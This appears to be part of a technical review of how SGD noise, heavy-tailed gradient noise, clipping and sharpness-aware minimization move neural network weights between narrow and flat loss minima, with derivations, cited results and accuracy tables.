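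Every point on the curve xy = 1 is a minimum. The curvature across the valley is x² + y², which is 2 at x = y = 1 and about 16 at x = 4, y = ¼. Now suppose that the target at each step is 1 + ξ, where ξ is random label noise with variance v. With the residual r = xy − 1 − ξ, the update is

x ← x − ηry

y ← y − ηrx

Let D = x² − y² measure the imbalance between the weights. Squaring the two updates and subtracting them cancels the cross terms, leaving

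D ← (1 − η²r²)·D

The valley floor is level, so the iterate can move along it without crossing a barrier. The curvature there is √(D² + 4), which falls as D shrinks. Without label noise, r goes to zero as the iterate reaches the floor, and D stops changing. With label noise, the average of r² stays at about v or above, so D keeps shrinking by a fraction of about η²v per step.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020) and Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) showed that SGD with label noise drifts towards flat minima. For small step sizes η, the drift rate is proportional to η² and to the noise variance. As *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) recounts, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) proved that this slow drift follows a deterministic ordinary differential equation. It is deterministic because the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, which is zero in directions along the valley floor. Under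 Adam, the same noise lowers a different measure of sharpness, closer to the penalties used to obtain sparse weights.

The general form of the drift follows from the extra loss that hovering causes. For small steps, this is ηTr(Σ)/4, where Σ is the noise covariance. When Σ = vH, it becomes (ηv/4)·Tr(H), which is lower where the valley is flatter. The iterate descends this extra loss and so drifts toward flatter regions.

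Hofmann's finite-step result for the two-weight network is that, near x = y = 1, D shrinks per step by a fraction of about

η²v/(1 − η)

The factor 1/(1 − η) appears because hovering adds to the residual, an effect that continuous-time models leave out. With label noise of standard deviation 0.1, D halves in about 686,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and in about 6,200 steps at 0.1. Simulations at four noise levels matched the formula. The formula breaks down at the stability limit, η = 1, where the rate becomes about 0.68√v and so depends on the standard deviation of the noise rather than its variance.

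Oscillation can maintain the residual without any noise. *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima* (Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin, 2026) sets the learning rate at each step to just under 2/λ, so that the iterate jumps from side to side across the valley. In a test on a network that learned to copy a smaller one, sharpness stayed about constant during 2,000 steps of ordinary SGD and fell only after the switch to this rule. The network could fit every label exactly, so its SGD noise should have faded as it learned, which would explain the lack of visible drift.

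Label noise can also change what a network learns. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) finds that label noise makes the second layer of a two-layer linear network oscillate. This oscillation moves the network out of the "lazy" regime, in which its hidden features barely change.

### When drift raises curvature

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, show that label noise can also drive SGD towards sharper minima. They use the approximation that SGD with a low learning rate minimises

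L + (η/4)·(average of |ĝ|²)

The loss L is constant along a valley floor, so the iterate drifts to where mini-batch gradients ĝ are smaller. If the network has one output, the average of |ĝ|² is proportional to Tr(H), so the drift lowers curvature. If it has several outputs with unequal label noise, the average of |ĝ|² and Tr(H) can be smallest at different points.

For example, a two-layer linear network can be trained to copy two inputs to two outputs whose labels have noise variances of 0.01 and 1.99. The hidden unit for the low-noise output also connects to the high-noise output, and errors there perturb this connection in proportion to the unit's activity. Making the unit less active reduces the perturbation, but its weight to the low-noise output must then grow to compensate. The larger weight adds little gradient noise because the labels at that output have little noise. Gradients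 are smallest on average when the low-noise output has a first-layer weight of 0.32 and a second-layer weight of 3.2. Tr(H) is then 24.4, compared with 8 at the flattest minimum, where SGD would settle if the two variances were equal.

*Learning the identity* (2026) simulated this network ten times at each of several levels of imbalance, and the weights settled near the predicted values. With no noise on one output, the formula has no finite solution, and the two layers keep drifting apart.

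Xu and colleagues also found sharper solutions under unequal label noise in fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers, with both squared-error and cross-entropy losses. The effect levelled off at extreme imbalance, which they attribute to limited training time. Sharpness stopped rising when they switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch descent, so the effect is not ordinary progressive sharpening. They suggest language data could have a similar effect, because common function words are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs.

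In their theory, every starting point that leads to a global minimum ends at the same sharpness. Sharpness must therefore rise during a run that starts below this value and fall during one that starts above it. This means we can learn little about which minima SGD tends to reach from whether sharpness rises or falls in a single run.

The effect on sharpness can also depend on how the network is scaled. Caporali and colleagues' method lowered sharpness under the neural-tangent-kernel parameterisation, which divides each layer's sum by the square root of its width. But it consistently raised sharpness under the mean-field parameterisation, which scales the output down further. They conjecture that the Hessian's largest eigenvalues lie closer together under the mean-field parameterisation, but have not tested this.

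### Flat regions where the noise vanishes

An iterate may also stay in a flat region because there is no noise there to move it. The online essay *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* makes this argument about degenerate directions, where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. For the models it studies, the noise covariance near a minimum is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise vanishes in those directions.

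The essay's main experiments used two-parameter landscapes with a line of minima leading to a flatter point. When the loss rose quadratically across the line, noise pushed the iterate off the line, and the gradient then moved it towards the flattest point. When the loss rose more slowly, so that every direction was degenerate, the iterate stayed at a constant distance from that point, although no barrier separated them.

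The two-weight model shows why. Suppose the output is xy, the target is zero plus label noise, and the iterate is on the line x = 0. The gradient is r·(y, x), so noise still moves x. The rule for D applies unchanged, and y² shrinks by a fraction of about η²v per step. If the output is x²y instead, the gradient is r·(2xy, x²), which is zero everywhere on the line. Close to the line, noise multiplies x by random factors near one, which tend to shrink it because a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves a net loss of 1 per cent. The noise therefore moves the iterate towards the line and fades as x approaches zero.

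The essay's evidence comes from models with one or two parameters. A large network at a minimum usually has some steep directions, and noise in those can produce drift along the flat ones. A ReLU unit that has become inactive on every example is a more realistic trap, because it receives no gradient and hence no noise. In Hofmann's model with a single ReLU unit, the iterate never leaves this state. Such flat regions trap SGD whether or not the noise elsewhere favours low curvature.

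### Telling the mechanisms apart

A lower final curvature is compatible with instability, drift and barrier crossing, but the three should leave different records during training:

| Observation | Linear instability | Drift along a valley | Barrier crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss during the move | Grows by a roughly constant factor per step | Stays level | Stays low for a long time, then rises briefly |
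| Departure times in repeated runs | Similar | No distinct departure | Widely spread and memoryless |
| Effect of a batch four times as large | Small, unless the minimum becomes stable | Four times as many steps | Exponent four times as large |
| Full-batch descent from successive checkpoints | Same minimum until the loss spikes, if it is stable without noise | A series of minima with gradually changing curvature | Same minimum until the crossing, then another |

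The batch-size test needs label noise, or some other noise that does not fade at the minimum. It should also use several batch sizes, since the exponential and proportional laws can look alike over a narrow range.

Records of the loss and curvature would help to interpret the experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which SGD noise moved a small network to a flatter region, while full-batch descent stayed where it was. Noise-driven instability and drift both fit that result. A spike in the loss within the first few dozen steps would point to instability, and a level loss with gradually falling curvature would point to drift.

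Such tests are clearest at a learning rate well below the stability limit. Near the limit, the iterate fluctuates more widely and drifts faster, so a run may drift along the valley and catapult out of it within the same few hundred steps.

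## What changes if the noise comes in rare, large jumps?

If gradient noise occasionally produces a very large step, the iterate can leave a basin in one update instead of through many small steps. The time it spends in the basin then depends on the basin's radius but not on the height of its barrier. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces such large steps.

### Power-law tails

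Gaussian noise hardly ever strays far from its typical size. A displacement of more than five standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million steps, and one of more than ten practically never does. Noise has a power-law tail if large displacements become rare much more slowly, so that for large x

probability of a displacement longer than x ≈ (c/x)^α

Here c sets the scale of the noise, and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α = 1.5, a jump ten times as long is about 32 times as rare. If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so σ and the hovering radius s are no longer defined.

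### Leaving in a single jump

Suppose the iterate is near the minimum when an update displaces it by more than R. It lands outside the basin, and descent then takes it to another minimum. It skips the slope in between, so the height of the barrier makes no difference. The chance of such a jump is about (c/R)^α per step, and the average wait is one over that chance:

residence time ≈ (R/c)^α

Since c is proportional to the learning rate η, the residence time grows as η^−α when η falls. The estimate is slightly too high, because smaller jumps sometimes carry the iterate part of the way. It is most accurate when large jumps are so rare that the iterate has time to slide back to the minimum between them.

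In the earlier parabolic well with λ = 1, η = 0.01 and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01, half of the displacements are shorter than 0.0067. Power-law noise with α = 1.5 has the same median if c = 0.00425.

| Radius R | Steps to leave, Gaussian noise | Steps to leave, power-law noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 × 10¹² | about 1,300 |
| 1 | about 4 × 10⁴⁴ | about 3,600 |

Heavy-tailed noise makes escape possible within a training run, but it also weakens the optimiser's tendency to stay longer in wide basins. Doubling a basin's radius multiplies the residence time by 2.8 under the power law and by about 10³² under Gaussian noise.

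### From Lévy processes to SGD

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2018), in *Metastable Behaviour of Small Noise Lévy-Driven Diffusions*, a paper first published in 2008, prove the single-jump law for continuous descent in one dimension. The noise in their model is ε times a Lévy process, a random motion with independent increments that can include jumps. They let ε go to zero and measure time in units that grow roughly as ε^−α. On that scale, the path turns into a series of jumps between minima. If the noise is symmetric, the rate of leaving a minimum is

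½(R₁^−α + R₂^−α)

where R₁ and R₂ are the distances to the two edges of its basin. The next basin is the one in which the jump happens to land, so a long jump can pass over several basins.

When the noise comes in rare, large jumps, the iterate keeps returning to every minimum, however shallow. With Gaussian noise and two wells, it moves to the deeper well and stays there on the corresponding time scale.

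Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, applied this theory to SGD. Gradient noise is usually assumed to be Gaussian because of the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values with finite variance approach a Gaussian distribution. If the gradients of individual examples had infinite variance, their averages would instead approach an α-stable distribution, which has a power-law tail for α below 2. Şimşekli and colleagues therefore modelled SGD as descent driven by α-stable noise. In their two-well example with α = 1.5, SGD spends 74 per cent of its time in the well with twice the radius of the other, whichever well is deeper.

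They also argued that escape under Gaussian noise is too slow to explain why SGD finds wide minima so quickly. SGD's speed is weak evidence for heavy-tailed noise, because linear instability and drift can also move it to flatter regions quickly.

The theorem describes continuous motion, while SGD moves in steps. Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019), in *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, derived a limit on the learning rate below which the two have similar exit times. Their proof needs some Gaussian noise in addition to the jumps. They also trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits to at least 90 per cent accuracy, then measured how long the weights took to move a distance of 1 with batches of 10 and no added noise. As the learning rate rose, the exit time differed more from its value at small steps, and the difference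 grew faster in larger networks. The experiment tests the effect of step size but does not show that the noise was heavy-tailed.

### What gradient clipping does

Many training runs use gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold without changing its direction. With clipping, an iterate cannot leave a wide basin in one jump. *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2024) shows that it typically leaves through the fewest large jumps possible and follows ordinary descent the rest of the time.

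Let b be the longest step that clipping allows. In one dimension, the number of jumps needed is

J = R/b, rounded up to a whole number

If b = 0.5, a basin of radius 0.4 needs one jump and a basin of radius 0.6 needs two. The jumps must come close together, because descent returns the iterate to the minimum in about 1/η steps when the curvature is near one. The chance of a large jump at any one step is about η^α. The chance of another within the next 1/η steps is therefore about η^α/η = η^(α−1). Multiplying the chance of the first jump by the chances of the J − 1 others gives η^(J(α−1)+1), so

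residence time ≈ η^−(J(α−1)+1)

apart from constant factors and for α above 1. With η = 0.001 and α = 1.2, this is about 4,000 steps for J = 1 and 16,000 for J = 2. With α = 1.5, the two times are about 32,000 and one million.

With clipping, lowering the learning rate η widens this gap, because each additional jump needed to leave a basin multiplies the residence time by η^−(α−1), which grows without limit as η falls. Without clipping, the ratio of residence times in a wide and a narrow basin stays at (R₂/R₁)^α for every low learning rate. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, prove that, with clipping, the share of time spent near the widest minima, those with the largest J, approaches one as η falls. The result requires that the iterate can get from any basin to any other by exits that use the minimum number of jumps. Otherwise it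 holds separately within each group of basins connected in this way.

They illustrated the theorem on a one-dimensional function with four minima. Two were about 0.2 from the nearest edge of their basin and two were more than 0.6 from it. With b = 0.5, the narrow basins need one jump and the wide ones two. They set α = 1.2 and η = 0.001, and started in a narrow basin. Each kind of noise had ten runs of ten million steps:

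| Noise | Where the iterate spent its time |
|---|---|
| Power-law, clipped | Almost entirely near the two wide minima |
| Power-law, unclipped | Near all four minima |
| Gaussian, clipped or unclipped | Trapped in the narrow starting basin |

The exponents alone would make a visit to a wide basin only about four times as long. This simulation also used noise scaled down by a factor of ten, which makes large jumps about 16 times as rare and so lengthens the visit further when a second jump is needed.

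The later paper *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2026) allows the noise distribution to depend on the iterate's position, as it does in SGD. At low learning rates, the exit time is again memoryless, and it is independent of where the iterate exits. In simulations with α = 1.2, changing b changes the exit time in steps, as J moves from one whole number to the next.

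These theorems keep the maximum step length b fixed while the learning rate η falls. Ordinary clipping limits the gradient instead, so the longest possible step shrinks in proportion to η, which may prevent escape by large jumps. For example, if gradients are clipped to a norm of 1 and η is 0.001, the iterate needs at least 1,000 steps to travel a distance of 1.

### Is real gradient noise heavy-tailed?

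Şimşekli and colleagues measured the noise in fully connected and convolutional networks trained on images. They pooled the noise values from all parameters and mini-batches and estimated a single α from them. The estimator uses the fact that a sum of K independent α-stable values is typically K^(1/α) times as large as one of them. On CIFAR-10, α was about 1.1 to 1.2 for the fully connected networks and 1.0 to 1.1 for the larger convolutional ones. Increasing the batch size hardly changed α.

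This method can find heavy tails where there are none. Suppose every parameter has Gaussian noise, but one in a hundred has noise 100 times as strong as the others. The list then contains many extreme values, although none is unusual for its own parameter. Correlated parameters cause a similar error. If all K values in a sum are equal, the sum is K times as large as each, and the estimated α is 1 even for Gaussian noise. A larger batch would shrink all the values by the same factor and leave that estimate unchanged. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) also warns that the measurement can misclassify a multidimensional Gaussian, and calls the question of heavy tails open.

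Xie and colleagues repeated the measurement in their work on escape times. According to *Adaptive Inertia* (2020), the noise looked heavy-tailed only when they compared different parameters, and was close to Gaussian across mini-batches. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) used formal statistical tests and also found power-law tails across parameters but often Gaussian-like noise across mini-batches. Escape depends on the variation across mini-batches, because that variation determines how far the next update can move the iterate.

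The batch size and the layer affect how Gaussian this variation is. In one of AlexNet's layers, *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) classed the noise of 5 per cent of parameters as Gaussian with batches of 64, but 74 per cent with batches of 2,048. In the first layer, the figure was about 95 per cent at every batch size. *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (Panigrahi, 2019) found that a Gaussian described the noise best for batches of 256 or more, at least early in training.

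Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum (2024), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, answered the objection by measuring each parameter separately over many mini-batches. They fitted a Gaussian and an α-stable distribution to the noise of about 10,000 parameters per network:

| Network and batch size | Error of Gaussian fit | Error of α-stable fit | Parameters better fitted by α-stable |
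|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b2 (images), 32 | 0.0180 | 0.0009 | 99.7% |
| CLIP base (images and text), 256 | 0.0040 | 0.0036 | 96.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (image generation), 4 | 0.0073 | 0.0068 | 94.9% |

The gradient noise in the image classifiers is clearly non-Gaussian, while the differences for the other two networks are small. The α-stable family has an extra adjustable parameter and comes arbitrarily close to a Gaussian as α approaches 2, so it should nearly always fit at least slightly better. A good fit to the whole distribution is also weak evidence about the rare values that would cause an escape.

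Battash and colleagues then tested escape in three-layer networks on small tabular datasets. They trained with batches of 256 until the network reached a minimum, switched to batches of 32, and counted the steps until it left. Over 100 runs at each learning rate, their power-law formula fitted the average escape times better than Xie and colleagues' exponential formula, which has the same number of free parameters. But Gaussian noise on level ground also gives a power law, because the escape time scales as R²/σ², which is proportional to η^−2. In a separate test with 1,000 runs, the probability that the network was still in the basin fell exponentially with time, as it does when Gaussian noise drives the iterate over a barrier.

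Noise can also lie between the Gaussian and Lévy models. *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (2026) cites evidence that the magnitudes of gradients passed back through a network are close to lognormal. A lognormal tail is heavier than a Gaussian one but eventually falls faster than any power law. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) concludes that SGD noise is neither Gaussian nor Lévy.

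Mini-batch noise from a finite dataset cannot have infinite variance at any given parameter values, because there are only finitely many possible batches. *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (2026) proves a version of this for a whole training run. The noise could still follow a power law over the range that matters for escape, up to jumps of length R. If R = 1 and η = 0.01, a jump of that length would require gradient noise of 100 in a single mini-batch.

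Measurements on language models have not settled the matter. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports an α of about 1.18 to 1.27 for one type of weight matrix in a 287-million-parameter model, but again pools the parameters. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) uses the 2019 estimator on a small GPT model and also plots the noise at randomly chosen parameters, where large values are more common than they would be under a Gaussian. Neither paper's measurements show how often a single update is long enough to leave a basin.

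### Adding large jumps on purpose

Wang and Rhee acknowledge the dispute over natural noise, but their training method does not depend on its outcome. They estimate the noise in a mini-batch gradient by subtracting the gradient of a much larger batch. They multiply this difference by a random number with a power-law tail, add it to an ordinary mini-batch gradient, and clip the resulting step. For the last 5,000 steps, they switch to large batches without the added noise.

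They tested the method on three image datasets, with α = 1.4 and five runs per setting. They measured sharpness as the average change in loss after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight.

| Training method | Accuracy, FashionMNIST | Accuracy, SVHN | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, SVHN | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
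| Large batch | 68.8% | 82.9% | 69.8% | 0.028 | 0.614 | 1.948 |
| Small batch | 68.9% | 85.9% | 74.5% | 0.008 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| Small batch, clipped | 68.4% | 86.0% | 74.2% | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| Added jumps, unclipped | 52.5% | 30.5% | 40.1% | 0.084 | 2.451 | 3.708 |
| Added jumps, clipped | 69.6% | 88.3% | 76.2% | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.023 |

Added jumps gave the flattest solutions in this table when they were clipped, but ruined training when they were not. A variant that used the same small batch for both parts of the gradient reached similar accuracy, but its CIFAR-10 solutions were no flatter than those of plain small-batch training. The small-batch runs had no low-noise final phase with large batches, which may explain part of the difference. The measurements do not show whether the added jumps moved the networks between basins.

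Wang and Rhee also tested alternating Adam updates with clipped, heavy-tailed SGD steps. Across three wide residual networks, accuracy rose from about 93.5% to 94.5–95.1% on CIFAR-10, and from about 75% to 76.8–78.2% on CIFAR-100. They compared this method with Adam alone, so the gain might come from the added SGD steps rather than their heavy tails. They also multiplied the whole gradient by a random positive number, which increased the average downhill step as well as the noise.

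Clipping made little difference in the runs without added jumps, which Wang and Rhee attribute to the lack of large single-step movements. It limited each step to a length of 0.25 for FashionMNIST and 1 for the other two datasets, so ordinary mini-batch noise in these networks apparently seldom produced longer steps.

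## Can a deliberately perturbed update eject the iterate from a narrow basin?

An optimiser can leave a narrow basin without gradient noise if it deliberately perturbs each update. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the best-known method of this kind. Whether the optimiser escapes depends on the basin's radius, the perturbation's length, the learning rate and the slope of the loss outside the basin.

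### SAM's two steps

SAM first moves a fixed distance ρ uphill, to a point called the probe:

θ⁺ = θ + ρ·g/|g|

Here g is the gradient at θ. SAM then goes back to θ and steps against the gradient measured at the probe:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ⁺)

The method tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the parameters, which favours places where the loss does not rise steeply nearby. Each update needs two gradient calculations instead of one.

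In a parabolic well of curvature λ, the probe is at z + ρ·sign(z), where sign(z) is +1 or −1 depending on the side of the minimum. The gradient there is λz + λρ·sign(z), so the update is

z ← (1 − ηλ)z − ηρλ·sign(z)

The first term is ordinary descent. The second is a kick towards the minimum, and its length ηρλ stays the same however close the iterate gets. The iterate therefore overshoots and ends up jumping between two points, +s and −s. Setting −s equal to (1 − ηλ)s − ηρλ gives the hovering radius:

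s = ηλρ/(2 − ηλ)

With ηλ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, s is about 0.005.

Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2022) prove in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that the same oscillation occurs in many dimensions. If one direction has greater curvature than all others and η is below 1/(2λ), where λ is now that largest curvature, almost every random start leads to oscillation along that direction, and displacements in the other directions shrink to zero. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) makes the wider point that SAM with a constant ρ does not settle at a minimum.

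### Bouncing across a valley and drifting along it

In a valley whose curvature varies along its length, SAM also drifts towards the wider parts. At a distance x from the valley floor, the extra loss of ½λx² slopes along the valley by ½x²∇λ. SAM measures the gradient at x = s + ρ. Each update therefore moves the iterate along the valley by about

−½η(s + ρ)²∇λ

Bartlett and colleagues prove this with explicit error terms. At low learning rates, the bounce size s is much smaller than the probe size ρ, so the probe causes much more of the drift than the bouncing does.

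This drift can be much faster than that from label noise. In the earlier two-weight network, label noise took about 686,000 steps to halve the imbalance at a learning rate of 0.01. By the formula above, SAM with ρ = 0.1 halves it in about 3,400 steps near the flattest minimum, because its drift is proportional to η rather than η².

Bartlett and colleagues also simulated the loss x²/(1 + y²/2) + y²/2, which becomes less steep in the x direction as y moves away from zero. Gradient descent went to the minimum at the origin. SAM, with η = 0.2 and ρ = 1, drifted to points with lower curvature and higher loss. When they added Gaussian noise to gradient descent instead, the iterate visited points of varying curvature without the same systematic drift.

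Mini-batches change which measure of curvature SAM reduces. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) shows that SAM reduces the largest Hessian eigenvalue when applied to the full dataset, and the sum of all eigenvalues when applied to single examples. In both cases the iterate reaches flatter regions without crossing a barrier.

### The pothole model

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues argue that SAM can also throw an iterate out of a pothole, the small, sharp pit in their model. Let λ̄ be the curvature of the surrounding broad basin in some direction, which they call the average curvature, and let λ be the higher curvature inside the pothole. They combine SAM with LLQR, a method that learns a preconditioner U. This is a matrix that multiplies the gradient so that the optimiser takes longer steps in flat directions. Both steps of their optimiser, LLQR+SAM,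 use U:

θ⁺ = θ + ρ·Ug/√(gᵀUg)

θ ← θ − ηU∇L(θ⁺)

Because U changes slowly, they assume that it reflects the broad basin and not the pothole, so that it equals 1/λ̄ in each direction. The probe then reaches a distance of ρ/√λ̄. The perceived sharpness μ = λ/λ̄ is 1 in the broad basin and large in the pothole, and the update along one direction becomes

z ← (1 − ημ)z − ημ·(ρ/√λ̄)·sign(z)

Each update adds a kick of length ημρ/√λ̄ and removes a fraction ημ of the displacement. Dividing the first by the second gives ρ/√λ̄, which they take as the scale of the hovering. They conclude that a pothole of radius R cannot hold the iterate if

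ρ/√λ̄ > R

Since μ cancels in the division, this criterion does not depend on how sharp the pothole is.

### Testing the criterion

The exact hovering radius, which the same paper derives in an appendix, does depend on μ:

s = ημ/(2 − ημ) · ρ/√λ̄

The iterate would approach a distance of ρ/√λ̄ if every kick pushed it the same way, but the kicks alternate in direction. When ημ is below 1, ρ/√λ̄ is therefore only an upper limit on the hovering radius, so it cannot show that the iterate leaves the basin. The table gives both distances in the model as multiples of ρ/√λ̄.

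| ημ | Hovering radius s | Farthest distance reached after starting near the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 19 | 19 |

The criterion gives the exact hovering radius only at ημ = 1. At ημ = 0.1, the iterate hovers at one nineteenth of the radius the criterion gives. For ημ between 1 and 2, it hovers outside that radius. Above 2, the pothole is linearly unstable, so the iterate leaves for any value of ρ.

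The steep parabola also stops describing the loss when ρ/√λ̄ exceeds R, because the probe then lands outside the pothole and the update uses the gradient of the broad basin. Suppose the broad basin is a parabola whose minimum lies at a distance D from the bottom of the pothole. If D is greater than ρ/√λ̄ + R, every step from inside the pothole moves the iterate towards the broad minimum, and it soon gets out. The criterion is then correct even when ημ is small, because the probe lands beyond the pothole's walls.

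A pothole near the middle of the broad basin can still hold the iterate. Take λ̄ = 1, η = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and R = 0.1, so the probe reaches five times as far as the edge:

- With D = 2, the first step from near the bottom carries the iterate out of the pothole.
- With D = 0.55, the iterate stops inside the pothole, 0.05 from its bottom. From there the probe lands exactly on the broad minimum, where the gradient is zero.
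- With D = 0, the iterate bounces inside the pothole at a distance of about 0.026 from its bottom.

The second case is an example of a general fault described in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025). For some values of ρ, SAM can stall at a point where the gradient is not zero, because the gradient at the probe is zero. This can happen to an iterate that has left a pothole if its probe lands on the pothole's bottom.

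### Does the preconditioner help?

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues say that the preconditioner multiplies SAM's hovering distance by 1/√λ̄. With the exact formula and the same η and ρ, the factor is

(2 − ηλ)/((2 − ημ)·λ̄^1.5)

When ηλ and ημ are both small, this is about 1/λ̄^1.5. In directions where λ̄ is below 1, the advantage over plain SAM is larger than the paper states, because the preconditioner lengthens the descent step as well as the probe. For example, if λ̄ = 0.01, λ = 1 and η = 0.01, LLQR+SAM hovers at a radius of 10ρ and plain SAM at ρ/199. Raising plain SAM's learning rate to 1 increases its hovering radius to ρ, and the two radii then differ by exactly the factor of 10 that the paper states. In a real network, other steep directions may make such a high learning rate unstable.

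The exact formula also better explains why the method might be selective. At η = 0.01 and equal λ̄, an iterate in a pothole with μ = 100 hovers 199 times as far out as one in the broad basin with μ = 1, whereas the simplified criterion assigns both the same distance.

The comparison is weakened by a difference in units. In plain SAM ρ is a distance, but in LLQR+SAM it has the units of the square root of a loss, so setting ρ to the same number in both does not give probes of equal length. The comparison also assumes that U = 1/λ̄, which is least reliable in flat directions, where the predicted advantage is greatest. Dufort-Labbé, Bacon and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks*, start U at the identity matrix and refit it periodically. They note that the fit constrains U only along directions that the gradients span. Where the gradient is close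 to zero, U may stay near the identity.

### The toy runs

The pothole paper illustrates escape on a two-dimensional surface with a flat basin at the origin and a sharp, ring-shaped basin at a radius of about 5. Four optimisers started inside the sharp basin but away from its minima, with the same learning rate and no added noise. Gradient descent and plain LLQR stayed trapped, while plain SAM and LLQR+SAM escaped. LLQR+SAM lowered the loss faster than plain SAM.

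In a second set of runs, all four optimisers started at the bottom of the sharp basin, and each received the same sequence of small Gaussian perturbations to its gradient. Again, only the two SAM variants escaped it. With a noise variance of 10⁻⁹, both reached the flat basin, and LLQR+SAM took a much shorter path than the other.

The noise in these runs mainly gave SAM a direction. The gradient is zero at the exact bottom of the basin, so SAM has no uphill direction there, but after even a tiny displacement it applies a full-length perturbation. Plain SAM escaped in both sets of runs, so these runs do not show that the preconditioner can free an iterate that plain SAM would leave trapped.

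### Accuracy on real tasks

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues then compared the methods on image classification and German-to-English translation. The scores below are averages with standard deviations over five runs, or three for ImageNet. BLEU measures translation quality by overlap with reference translations. The ImageNet row replaces SAM with F-SAM, a variant that builds its probe from the part of the mini-batch gradient that differs from a running average.

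| Task and network | Baseline | LLQR | SAM | LLQR+SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 95.10 ± 0.14 | 95.27 ± 0.19 | 95.54 ± 0.14 | 95.92 ± 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.14 ± 0.19 | 96.37 ± 0.11 | 96.65 ± 0.16 | 96.85 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 96.94 ± 0.09 | 97.04 ± 0.08 | 97.43 ± 0.09 | 97.64 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet-110 | 97.18 ± 0.17 | 97.21 ± 0.08 | 97.63 ± 0.09 | 97.86 ± 0.04 |
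| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 75.65 ± 0.28 | 76.32 ± 0.35 | 76.70 ± 0.18 | 78.14 ± 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 79.27 ± 0.18 | 79.53 ± 0.39 | 81.13 ± 0.21 | 81.82 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 82.50 ± 0.18 | 82.80 ± 0.37 | 84.83 ± 0.06 | 85.30 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-110 | 83.96 ± 0.25 | 84.40 ± 0.46 | 86.20 ± 0.18 | 86.67 ± 0.21 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.60 ± 0.31 | 78.05 ± 0.12 | 77.92 ± 0.07 | 78.61 ± 0.16 |
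| Translation (BLEU) | 34.24 ± 0.27 | 34.51 ± 0.12 | 34.20 ± 0.19 | 34.57 ± 0.09 |

On images, combining LLQR with SAM beat SAM alone every time, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. On TinyImageNet, LLQR alone lowered accuracy by about one point, yet adding it to SAM raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.1 points. In translation, the combination was only 0.06 BLEU ahead of LLQR alone, well within the spread, and SAM alone did not beat the baseline. The CIFAR scores are the best test accuracies reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic for every method.

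A further experiment, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, is more directly relevant to the pothole model because it used the preconditioner for the probe but not for the descent step. In the model, this increases both the probe length and the hovering radius over plain SAM by a factor of 1/√λ̄. Accuracy was 81.23 ± 0.14, against 81.13 ± 0.21 for plain SAM. Most of the accuracy gain appeared only when the preconditioner was also applied to the descent step, where it could help simply by speeding up progress in flat directions.

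### Other reasons why SAM might help

None of the accuracy experiments measured whether the networks had been in narrow basins or had left them. We would expect higher accuracy if SAM moved them out, but several other effects of SAM could also produce it.

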